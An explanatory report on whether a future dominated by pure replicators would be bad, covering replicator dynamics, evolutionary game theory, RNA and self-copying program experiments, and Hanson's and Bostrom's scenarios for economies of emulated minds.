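# Pure replicator futures: what they would be like and whether they would be bad

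## Replicators, selection and what a pure replicator is

A pure replicator is an agent or pattern that puts everything it has into surviving and making more of itself. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the gene is the standard example, and several writers on the long-term future have since applied it to computer programs, copied human minds and whole civilisations. They are concerned with what happens after a very long period of open competition. Art, friendship and rest take time and resources. A competitor that does without them has more left for copying, and its descendants may eventually hold most of all resources. The question is whether a future dominated by the best replicators would contain anything of value.

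In *The future of human evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described scenarios in which unguided evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. He was arguing against the common view that evolution steadily leads to higher and worthier life. His argument needs a claim about how selection works and a claim about what is valuable. The claim about selection rests on fairly simple mathematics, which supports less than people sometimes conclude from it.

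### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Dawkins brought the word "replicator" into general use in the 1970s because he wanted a broader term than "gene". He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Taken literally, that includes any sheet of paper that has been photocopied. It is more useful here to define a replicator as anything that leaves copies of itself and whose own features affect how many copies it leaves. Genes, programs, minds and sets of values can all meet this narrower definition.

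Dawkins described three properties of replicators: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity is a property of the pattern, not of any physical object, since no single strand of DNA lasts long. He also distinguished the replicator from its "vehicle", the body that carries it and interacts with the environment. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor" because he thought "vehicle" sounded too passive. The distinction between replicator and vehicle matters for welfare because the animal feels hunger, not the genes it carries.

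A population of replicators undergoes selection under certain conditions, which *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) summarizes. Members of the population must vary, their offspring or copies must resemble them, at least in the features that matter for reproduction, and the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates. Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while all this holds. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited, but Godfrey-Smith has since argued for the weaker claim that change can follow but need not.

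Lewontin applied the conditions to molecules, cells, organisms and populations, since they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or a particular kind of thing. They also don't require scarcity, despite the phrase "struggle for existence". Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that offspring need only resemble their parents more than chance would produce, so exact copying is unnecessary and replicators in Dawkins's strict sense are a special case.

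### The replicator equation

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of replicator increases in a given environment. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) describes it as average reproductive success. Fitness need not be linked to health, intelligence or merit, and a type that is fit in one environment can be unfit in another.

The standard way to write selection down is the replicator equation:

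dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and the shares of all the types add up to 1. The fitness of type i is f_i, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. The term dx_i/dt is the rate at which the share of type i is changing at time t. A type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below, and the change is faster the further its fitness is from the average.

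The equation follows from ordinary growth. Suppose type i has n_i members and grows at rate f_i, so that dn_i/dt = f_i n_i. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄. The type's share is n_i divided by the total population, so it grows at the difference between the two rates, f_i − f̄.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, date the equation to 1978 and its name to 1983, and add that it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. The equation can also describe cultural change. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that it also results when individuals don't reproduce but imitate others who are doing better, with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

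What follows relies mainly on two properties. First, adding the same amount to every type's fitness doesn't affect how their shares change, because the average rises by the same amount and each type's difference from it stays the same. Second, the ratio between any two types' shares, x_i/x_j, grows or shrinks at the rate f_i − f_j, regardless of the rest of the population. Sigmund calls this second property the quotient rule.

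### A difference of one per cent

Suppose copiers and musicians live side by side, and the musicians start as 99% of the population. The copiers put all their resources into copying and grow at rate 1, multiplying by e (about 2.7) each generation. The musicians differ only in spending 1% of their resources on music, so they grow at rate 0.99. This assumes that growth is proportional to the resources spent on copying and that music brings no copies in return.

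The musicians' odds against the copiers are then 99 to 1. By the quotient rule, these odds shrink as e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of generations. The musicians fall to 1% of the population when the odds reach 1 to 99, a decrease by a factor of 99 × 99. That takes 2 ln 99 / 0.01 generations, or about 919.

The musicians decline slowly at first. They still make up 97% of the population after 100 generations and 83% after 300, but they fall to half by about generation 460 and to a fifth by generation 600. The time scales inversely with the handicap. The fall that takes these musicians 919 generations would take about 92 for a type that gave 10% to music, and about 9,200 for one that gave 0.1%. If a generation lasts 25 years, 919 generations take about 23,000 years; if it lasts half an hour, they take 19 days.

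A 1% difference is small by the standards of biology. Lewontin cites a case in the evening primrose where pollen of one type outperforms its rival by 2.7 to 1, and calculates that the inferior gene would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the process. With a 1% difference, the musicians' odds take 230 generations to fall tenfold.

While the population has room to grow, the number of musicians multiplies by about 2.69 every generation, even as their share falls towards 1%. Crowding that lowers both growth rates by the same amount leaves the odds on the same path, but once the total stops growing, a falling share means falling numbers. In a population fixed at one billion, the musicians would go from 990 million to 10 million over the 919 generations, and about 1,600 generations later the equation would give less than one individual. So for anyone who cares about the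 total amount of music rather than the musical fraction of the population, it matters whether there is a ceiling on population and how soon it is reached.

### What the equation leaves out

The arithmetic is exact, but it describes a very simplified world in which nothing new ever appears. Traulsen and Hauert class the replicator equation among "non-innovative" dynamics because a type with a share of zero stays at zero. A type that dies out never returns, and a type missing at the start never arrives. The equation can therefore show how copiers affect musicians once both exist, but not whether anyone would ever build, breed or become a copier.

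The equation also leaves out chance. It treats the population as infinitely large, so even the smallest advantage is certain to win. Real populations are finite, and types with an advantage often die out anyway. The Moran process, which Traulsen and Hauert describe, is a simple model of this. At each step, one individual, chosen at random with probability proportional to fitness, produces an identical offspring, which replaces another individual chosen at random regardless of fitness. In a population of N, a single newcomer with no advantage has a 1 in N chance that its descendants will eventually take over.

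Their formula gives a single copier among 999 musicians about a 1% chance of taking over, ten times the chance of a neutral newcomer. In the other 99% of cases, its line dies out. But if copiers keep appearing independently, about 70 of them are enough to make a takeover more likely than not. A single musician among 999 copiers has about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of taking over.

The model does not include space because its population is "well mixed", meaning that each member is equally likely to meet any other. In a population spread over territory, arriving first can matter more than copying fastest, and the equations need extra terms for movement.

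The model leaves out foresight, the omission that matters most for human affairs. Its types only inherit or imitate, whereas people can notice that music is disappearing and decide to do something about it. They can also change fitness itself, since f_i depends on the environment, which includes laws. A rule that reduced the copiers' growth by 2% would leave them at 0.98 against the musicians' 0.99, and the musicians' share would then grow. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that modifies the fitness function of future intelligent life.

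Finally, the equation describes one population at one level, whereas selection often acts on several levels at once and in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a "red" mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell. The abnormal particle would take over if this were the only process, but mould that carries only that particle dies, so selection among whole organisms limits its spread.

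### When fitness depends on the company

The musicians' fitness was fixed. Lewontin thought that selection often depends on the make-up of the population, and that this might even be the rule. When fitness depends on who else is present, quite different outcomes become possible.

The classic illustration is the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price devised to explain why animals of the same species so often settle their quarrels by roaring and posturing and not by wounding each other. In Sigmund's version there are two inherited programs of behaviour. A Hawk escalates until one side is injured or dead. A Dove flees as soon as the opponent gets rough. The winner of a contest gains G in fitness, the loser of an escalated fight pays C, and C is larger than G. Two Hawks, or two Doves, are equally likely to win against each other. The average payoffs are therefore:

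| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (G − C)/2 | G |
| Dove | 0 | G/2 |

A lone Hawk among Doves wins every contest and earns G, while the Doves earn G/2, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks earns nothing, which is still better than the negative payoff the Hawks get from fighting one another, so Doves spread. The population settles where the two types earn the same, with Hawks making up a share G/C of the population and Doves the rest.

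Let G be 2 and C be 4. A population of Doves alone averages 1 per contest. The stable mixture is half Hawks and half Doves, and both types average 0.5, so selection halves the population's average fitness as it moves from all Doves to the mixture. In general, the average at the stable mixture is (G/2)(1 − G/C), which is always below the G/2 that Doves would average by themselves. *Games of multicellularity* (2016) finds a similar gap in a model that includes mutation, where average fitness at equilibrium in the hawk–dove game is lower with no mutation than at the highest mutation rate.

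Selection does not always make a population better at surviving and reproducing, though this is widely assumed. The assumption holds when fitness values are fixed. In the music example, average fitness rises from 0.9901 to 0.9999 as the copiers take over. When payoffs depend on others, the assumption can fail completely. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Sigmund uses, two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn nothing, but a defector always does better than a cooperator against the same opponent. Defectors therefore take over, and the average payoff falls from 10 to 0.

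The outcome can also depend on how common each strategy is at the start. If the same two players meet repeatedly, they can use a strategy called Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Sigmund's payoffs imply that with ten rounds on average, Tit for Tat drives out constant defection if more than about one player in eighteen uses it, and dies out below that threshold. With three or more types, the shares can cycle, as they would in a population of rock, paper and scissors players. Sigmund reports such a cycle among three kinds of male mating behaviour in a species of lizard. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that numerical simulations show chaos with as few as four types.

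This kind of coexistence protects only differences that help a type replicate. Doves persist alongside Hawks only because fleeing leaves more copies than fighting when Hawks are common. If some Doves also gave up a little fitness to make music, the ratio of musical to unmusical Doves would shrink exactly as before, by the quotient rule, while the balance between Hawks and Doves stayed the same. Music, or anything else that uses resources without producing more copies, would need some other protection to persist.

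### The process, the agent and the outcome

In this report, a pure replicator is a replicator that puts all its resources into surviving and copying itself, and none into anything else. It may or may not feel anything. For minds, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) adds a further condition in *The Universal Plot*, which is indifference to how pleasant or unpleasant experience is.

What counts as "anything else" depends on the surroundings. A bird's song helps it make copies of itself if it attracts a mate, but not if no mate can hear it. A pure replicator might therefore do elaborate and even beautiful things for as long as doing them led to more copies, and stop when it no longer did. Purity is also a limiting case. The musicians, at 99%, are nearly pure, and they are outcompeted only because someone purer is present. If everyone gave the same 1% to music, selection would have no difference to act on,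 and the music could go on indefinitely.

Writers on this subject often conflate selection, which is a process, with the pure replicator, which is a kind of agent, and a world full of pure replicators, which is an outcome. Selection can happen without pure replicators. In the human immune system, cells that happen to bind an invader multiply, and later generations bind it more tightly, but the process serves the body. A pure replicator can also spread without selection. If one copied itself without error into an empty world, it would fill that world, but there would be no variation, so Lewontin's conditions would never hold. A world full of pure replicators could also come about by design or by accident, without a long contest, and a contest heading towards that outcome could stop halfway.

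Variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying are enough to establish that selection is at work among minds, firms or machines. To conclude that selection will produce a world of pure replicators, one also has to show that the things people value reduce how many copies an agent makes, with no offsetting gain in copies, that types willing to drop those things will appear, and that nobody changes the rules in the meantime. Whether such a world would be bad is a separate question that depends on what these agents would be like, which the replicator equation does not describe.

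## Molecules and programs selected for copying alone

Nobody has observed a pure replicator with a mind, but researchers have produced molecules and computer programs that come close to the definition. They did this by building environments that select only for copying. The oldest and most famous case is the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose order carries genetic information.

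### A virus in a test tube

The RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, carries genes for the virus's coat and for part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put this RNA in a tube with purified replicase and a supply of nucleotides, where it no longer needed to build a coat, infect a cell or provide its own enzyme. They wanted to know what would happen to the RNA molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical ...", as fast as possible.

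The first tube held 0.25 ml. After 20 minutes at 35°C, the experimenters moved 0.02 ml into a second tube with fresh enzyme and nucleotides, and they repeated this step until they had made 74 transfers. They shortened the incubation in stages from 20 minutes to 5 so that the molecules that were completed first kept their advantage.

The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had disappeared from the product, and by the 74th the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. The 1967 paper doesn't give the length in nucleotides, but *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reports a change from 3,600 to 550. A popular version, repeated in *Viruses and Evolution*, has the RNA shrinking from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 in 74 generations, a 95% loss that matches neither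 paper. It also counts transfers as generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so to keep pace with the dilution the population had to double between three and four times per tube, or about 270 times over the whole experiment.

Shorter molecules took over because the enzyme finishes copying them sooner. But length accounts for only part of the increase in copying speed. With as much RNA present as the enzyme could handle, the final variant took up nucleotides 2.6 times as fast as the original. Each copy needed only 17% as many nucleotides, so new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). Shortening alone would have made them appear only about six times as fast. Mills and colleagues inferred that the variant also interacted more efficiently with the enzyme.

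The RNA could shrink only so far, because the replicase has to recognise its template, and random fragments of the viral RNA could not complete copying. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. Another review, *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, points out that the supplied enzyme, not the RNA itself, did the copying. The RNA still counts as a replicator here because its features affected how often the enzyme copied it, though it could persist only in a tube that someone kept restocking.

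Levisohn and Spiegelman, from the same laboratory, then cut the supply of one nucleotide to a hundredth of the usual amount and obtained a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 for an earlier fast variant. The two did not differ noticeably in length. In another series, they added a drug that interferes with copying. With the drug present, the variant they selected doubled in 2.0 minutes and its parent in 4.1, but without the drug both doubled in 1.0. Once the molecules were short, selection acted on whatever else limited copying in each experiment.

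### Programs that use a neighbour's code

A replicator can also lose its copying machinery if it can use another replicator's. In the early 1990s Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs competed for processor time and memory. He started it with a single hand-written "ancestor" of 80 instructions, which copied itself into free memory, sometimes with errors. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They had fewer instructions to copy, so they multiplied quickly wherever they had suitable neighbours. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes them as parasites that feed off other self-replicators. Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among Tierra's programs.

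Like Spiegelman's RNA, a parasite in Tierra relies on something else to copy it. The RNA received fresh enzyme with every transfer, however many molecules used it, but parasites take up memory that the hosts they rely on could have occupied. Their advantage therefore shrinks as they become common, much as the Hawks' did in the hawk–dove game.

Avida, a similar system, adds one rule that gives more running time to programs that perform certain calculations. The calculations don't directly help a program copy itself, but the extra running time lets it make more copies. A program that dropped the calculations to save instructions could end up with fewer descendants.

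### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida began with a working self-copier, so they cannot show whether one would arise unaided. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program and separated the halves. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a run could rewrite either half. No rule rewarded copying or any other behavior.

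Self-copying programs nevertheless took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds, and did so about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. In runs of only 128 rounds, they took over 3 times in 1,000, so the random starting strings seldom included a successful self-copier. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and one another.

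Two of the original researchers have since helped to weaken that conclusion. The 2024 study could recognise a self-copier only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects one when it first appears. They then counted how many programs each method went through to find one. Interacting programs needed about 5 million on average and purely random strings 29 million. Random strings in which half the bytes were working instructions needed only 450,000, and a further adjustment that made exact copying easier reduced this to 94,000. These last two methods had an advantage because the researchers chose the mix of bytes with self-copiers in mind. Even so, interaction does not look especially good at finding self-copiers. Self-copiers do need it to spread, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

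Whether self-copiers arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and never saw a self-copier arise. The shortest they could write by hand took 60 bytes. None arose even in a variant they designed so that 25 bytes were enough. Yet when they added a hand-written self-copier to either version, its copies often took over quickly, so pure replicators can spread through a world that doesn't produce them on its own.

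In one of their experiments, the successful programs were longer than they needed to be. The programs, in a language called Forth, lay on one continuous tape, and the processors started at random points along it. The typical self-copier had a short working part behind a long stretch of code that did nothing. This idle code slowed copying, but it probably persisted because it made processors less likely to start partway through the working part, which would usually cause an error. The same padding would have been a handicap in Spiegelman's test tube.

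### RNA that has to make its own enzyme

In later experiments, a group in Japan that included Norikazu Ichihashi and Tetsuya Yomo did not supply the replicase. They used an RNA of about 2,000 nucleotides that carries the gene for the main part of the enzyme, and supplied the bacterial machinery that translates genes into proteins. An RNA gets copied only if it, or another RNA nearby, carries a working gene. Copying errors sometimes delete the gene, producing a parasite of about 220 nucleotides that the enzyme copies much faster than the full-length "host".

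In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues first ran the system in an ordinary tube. Parasites, which copied faster than the hosts, appeared within 5 to 10 hours and reached about a hundred times the hosts' concentration. The supply of new enzyme fell as the hosts declined, and repeated dilution then removed both kinds until neither was detectable.

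The researchers then divided the same mixture into water droplets in oil, with a radius of about a thousandth of a millimetre. The numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, and both survived. At low concentrations, a host often ends up in a droplet with no parasite, where its enzyme copies only host RNA. If parasites are distributed at random and there is an average of one for every four droplets, a host has a 78% chance (e^(−0.25)) of being in a droplet without any. Over 215 hours, the hosts also evolved resistance. When Bansho and colleagues tested the replicase from an evolved host, it copied host RNA but no detectable amount of parasite.

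*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a droplet experiment of 240 five-hour rounds. It began with one kind of RNA and ended with three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Until about round 190, the lineages' shares swung widely, and some lineages repeatedly went from dominant to rare. All five coexisted for roughly the last 50 rounds. Two further runs, branched off about a third of the way through the main one, also produced several coexisting lineages, though with different mutations.

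The researchers tested which host's enzyme copied which RNA to find out how the lineages depended on one another. At round 120, each of the two host lineages relied on its own enzyme. By round 228, the enzyme of one host, HL2, copied all five kinds of RNA. One parasite could use only that enzyme, while the other could use any host's.

Simulations suggested that these relationships allowed the RNAs to coexist. HL2 copied slightly faster than a second host, HL1, and resisted the general parasite better, so it would have displaced HL1 if its own specialist parasite had not limited its growth. Without the general parasite, HL1 would have displaced HL2. The laboratory evidence is weaker. Removing HL2 did eliminate its specialist parasite, as predicted, but in the other removal experiments the removed RNA soon reappeared. When the researchers restarted the system with one RNA from each lineage,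 four persisted for at least 22 rounds, but the third host, HL3, soon vanished. They suspect that HL3 had relied on an RNA they did not isolate.

The later stage was cooperative only in a loose sense, though Quanta Magazine (2022) described it as a change from competition to cooperation. HL2's enzyme copies every member of the network, including parasites, and Mizuuchi and colleagues found no direct exchange of benefits. The complexity lay in the number of kinds of molecule and their dependence on each other, not in their length, since the host molecules were still about 2,000 nucleotides long.

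Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, did observe longer molecules. They used two RNAs, one carrying the replicase gene and the other carrying the gene for an enzyme that makes one of the nucleotides. In droplets, some joined end to end into a single RNA with both genes. The linked RNA takes longer to copy, but its two genes can't end up in different droplets. By round 79 it had accumulated its own pattern of mutations, evidence that it had persisted as a separate lineage. It remained rare, at less than a tenth of the concentration of either separate RNA. The experimenters had to dilute the mixture heavily at intervals to hold back parasites. In a control run without the extra dilution, parasites multiplied and both separate RNAs fell to undetectable levels.

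### Why some replicators shrink and others diversify

A gene survives this kind of selection if copying depends on it. In 1967 the experimenters provided the replicase, so the gene for it only made the molecule longer. In the Japanese experiments, some molecule in the population had to carry the gene for copying to continue.

That is not enough to save it. In the ordinary tube, the enzyme drifted freely and copied whatever it met, so a molecule without the gene got the full benefit without the burden of carrying it. Droplets kept much of the benefit with the RNA that produced it. *Conditions Enabling the Persistence of Cooperating Synthetase, Ligase, and Mutation-Inhibitor Catalytic Polymers* reviews modelling work in which limited movement on a surface can do the same without walls, allowing cooperating RNAs to escape parasites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues likewise found that confining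 programs to a grid slowed takeovers and made it easier for different self-copiers to coexist.

Parasites destroyed the system in the tube but helped to diversify it in droplets. When a parasite specialises on one host, hosts that resist it gain an advantage, and a new host can support another parasite. In the simulations in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, networks of one host and one parasite, or two hosts and one parasite, survived under a broader range of conditions than the other small networks tested.

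However, droplets protect complexity only if their contents don't mix too often. Yukawa, Yoshiyama and colleagues varied how they diluted and stirred the same RNA system in *The influence of environmental conditions on diversity and extinction* (2026). Frequent stirring brought hosts and parasites together too often and undermined their coexistence. It also lowered the concentration of RNA, which may have let slightly harmful mutations build up by chance. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) describes a downward spiral in which those mutations lowered the concentration further, until the RNA died out.

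A replicator that does its own copying faces another trade-off. It is under pressure to be short, but it can't lose the part that does the copying. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* explains that RNAs able to copy RNA have generally been large and complex, which makes them hard to copy. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much smaller one.

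### From test tubes to the far future

These experiments support the prediction that, in a future of open competition, selection will tend to remove a feature if copying does not depend on it and variants without it arise. As with the bird's song, whether a feature matters for copying depends on the surroundings. The musicians' music was like the coat gene in Spiegelman's tube, because copying did not depend on it. If music helped its makers win customers or allies, and they kept enough of the gain, it would be more like the replicase gene in a droplet. Predicting what competition would remove therefore requires knowing which resources are scarce, who provides the means of copying and how far free riders can share in what others produce.

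The experiments also show that selection for copying can produce several kinds of replicator that depend on one another in complicated ways, rather than a uniform population of minimal copiers. This does little to answer Bostrom's worry, because his scenarios already included complex and intelligent organisation. Every lineage in the RNA network persisted because it got copied, and the network's complexity is not evidence of anything more than selection for copying.

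The analogy is weak in other respects too. The chemists supplied enzymes and translation machinery that had already evolved in living cells. The experimenters set the rules, and the molecules could not plan ahead to change them. Above all, the researchers measured concentrations, sequences and rates of copying in systems that nobody has reason to think can feel. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments whether a mind under similar pressure would lose its capacity for enjoyment, or keep it because enjoyment helped it do whatever got it copied.

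## Economies of emulated minds

An emulated mind is a human mind that runs as software on a computer. Nobody has made one. Bostrom describes how engineers might do it by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and using image-processing software to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strength of their connections. A powerful enough computer would then run models of all those neurons together. The resulting mind would start with a particular person's skills, affections and sense of humour, so selection could remove something of value, which it could not do in Spiegelman's test tubes.

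The economist Robin Hanson calls such minds "ems", and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard economics and social science to the society they would form. In his summary, an employer trains one em to do a job and then copies it a million times. He thought ems might become cheap within about a century and would then displace humans in most jobs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and thought Hanson gave weak reasons for expecting ems before human-level artificial intelligence. The economic argument depends only on whether minds can be copied, not on which kind comes first, and Bostrom applies it to both.

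### Why copying drives income down

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has long done so, and Bostrom attributes this partly to how slowly humans reproduce. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. People also want far fewer children than they could support. Hardly any men donate sperm at every opportunity, as they would if they wanted as many offspring as possible.

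Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires fit the conditions in which they evolved rather than present ones. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would favour people who wanted many children or strongly disliked contraception. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged about nine children per woman in the study he cites.

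A copy of a trained adult is already trained and can immediately start working or making more copies, so Bostrom thinks a population of ems could double in days or less. Even if most ems didn't want to copy themselves, those that did would soon outnumber the rest.

Suppose the number of ems doubles every week and the economy doubles every four weeks, far faster than economies grow today. After four weeks, 16 times as many ems share twice the output, so income per em is an eighth of its starting level. After twelve weeks it is 1/512. Income per em stops falling when one more copy would earn only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity, which is subsistence for an em.

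The em population could grow large without anyone wanting it to. While a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and copying continues until the profit is gone. This is one answer to Bill Woolsey, who asked in a comment on Econlib (2016) why anyone would want so many ems, since they don't arrive as a side effect of sex and the humans who own the hardware could use it for other things. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that factories could make ems so quickly that their numbers would push wages close to subsistence, the level at which most humans and animals in history have lived.

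Sharing the wealth would not prevent this by itself. Bostrom points out that a scheme guaranteeing every em a minimum income, with no limit on copying, would soon go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. Settling space would not prevent it either. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow them.

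Hanson had made a similar argument about the very long run in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income growth must therefore end, with or without ems, while groups that want large families keep growing. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* likewise suggests that the modern era may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods, in which population growth absorbs any gain in output. Hanson and Bostrom both assume that nobody limits reproduction, so the argument would fail if a limit on copying held everywhere.

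In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan disputed a different part of the forecast, Hanson's assumption that the economy would double every month. Hanson bases this partly on 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days, and partly on how much growth sped up when farming and then industry arrived. Caplan argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce materials, would slow such an economy down. In the later exchange on Econlib, he called odds of one in a million generous. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before the earlier jumps in growth. Caplan may well be right about the speed, but slower growth would not keep wages up. If output grew more slowly and copying stayed as easy, income per em would fall to subsistence sooner.

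A world of poor ems is not yet a world of pure replicators, but poverty leaves minds with no spare resources to use on things that bring no return. Bostrom's two scenarios describe what might be lost next.

### Outsourced minds and joyless workers

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people become ems and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate single mental functions and connect one mind's module to another's. Modules that meet a common standard can work with more other modules and so earn more, which moves the market towards standard modules. An em then has little reason to keep its own ability to do arithmetic when it can rent a better module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Some ems prefer to do these things themselves,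 but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

By the end, the economy consists of modules and vast assemblies of them, some much cleverer than any human and possibly none of them conscious. Bostrom compares the assemblies to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings, and the single modules to pieces of code, which people delete without qualms. He thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one in a brain. In his view, the catastrophe would be that no one was left to benefit from the wealth. This outcome depends on whether such capable systems can work without consciousness, which is disputed.

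Whether minds would split into separate modules also depends on standardisation. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, and both might need a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom compares this to the economics of the firm, where the cost of dealing with outsiders limits how much a company buys from them. He accepts the possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design for neurons, but software could copy modules at will, send far more information between minds and use structures that neurons can't easily form.

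In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious. People enjoy jokes, games, love, dancing and conversation for their own sake, and Bostrom thinks they do so because these inclinations helped their ancestors reproduce. The inclinations may not keep helping, and the fittest way of life might be endless drab work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He considers such a world radically impoverished even though somebody is there to experience it. He does not say whether the workers suffer, feel nothing much or are quite content, and the argument about Hanson's ems is largely over this question.

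Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe either that competition leads there by default or that it doesn't.

### Whether play would survive as display

Wealth cannot fully explain apparently useless behaviour, since our Pleistocene ancestors danced and joked too. Biologists explain much of it as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so a peahen that prefers large tails tends to get a healthy mate. Similarly, a witty or generous person shows qualities that are hard to fake. If future minds still had to prove their abilities to one another, play and art might survive as useful ways of doing so.

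Bostrom thinks this is hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and an em can copy itself without one. Minds may also find more efficient ways to prove what they are. Banks already rely more on statements and ownership papers than on a customer's expensive watch, and an auditor might inspect an em directly and certify its abilities. Finally, extravagant displays are not necessarily good, and Bostrom says future ones might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and young men's displays of toughness can end in gang violence.

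The point about mating is limited, because ems would still have allies, employers and rivals to show off to, as people do now. The point about auditing depends on how easily an outsider can measure a mind. Caplan (2016) thinks copying would make this very easy, because an employer could run a few dozen copies of an em, give them overwhelming incentives and see what they achieved. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on the same page, objected that this works only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay so for long periods of the ems' own time. If he is right, ems would still have reasons to judge one another's character, and some display would survive, but only in forms that convey information. Forms that do so using fewer resources could replace ones that are a pleasure to watch.

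### Who works in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's ems are closer to ordinary people than Bostrom's outsourcers or drudges are. Scanning a brain to make an em destroys the brain. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, the first ems would come from high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, and soon afterwards from very promising young children. Employers would then make enormous numbers of copies of the few who did best. Hanson suggests that the closest comparison to these ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today.

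As Alexander summarises the book, ems might run at a thousand times human speed. A one-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like about forty days, so they would rarely travel and would live in dense cities. Within a few years there could be trillions of them, working very long hours for little more than the cost of running them. Humans who had savings at the start would grow extremely rich. The era would last a year or two of human time, which is thousands of years for the ems, and Hanson does not try to predict what would follow.

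Hanson still thinks the lives would be good. He says, in a passage Caplan quotes in Bet On It, that a poor em need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or dirt. Its work would usually be at least somewhat challenging. It could have excellent entertainment when it wasn't working and a comfortable retirement of indefinite length once it could no longer compete. Poverty would be less shameful than in a rich society because nearly everyone would be poor. Most ems would also be copies of people who like hard work. He advises readers who dislike this future to first try to see it as its inhabitants would, and to listen to what they might say against the present.

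Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* argues that long hours do not make people unrecognisable. It notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we have no trouble understanding them as human beings.

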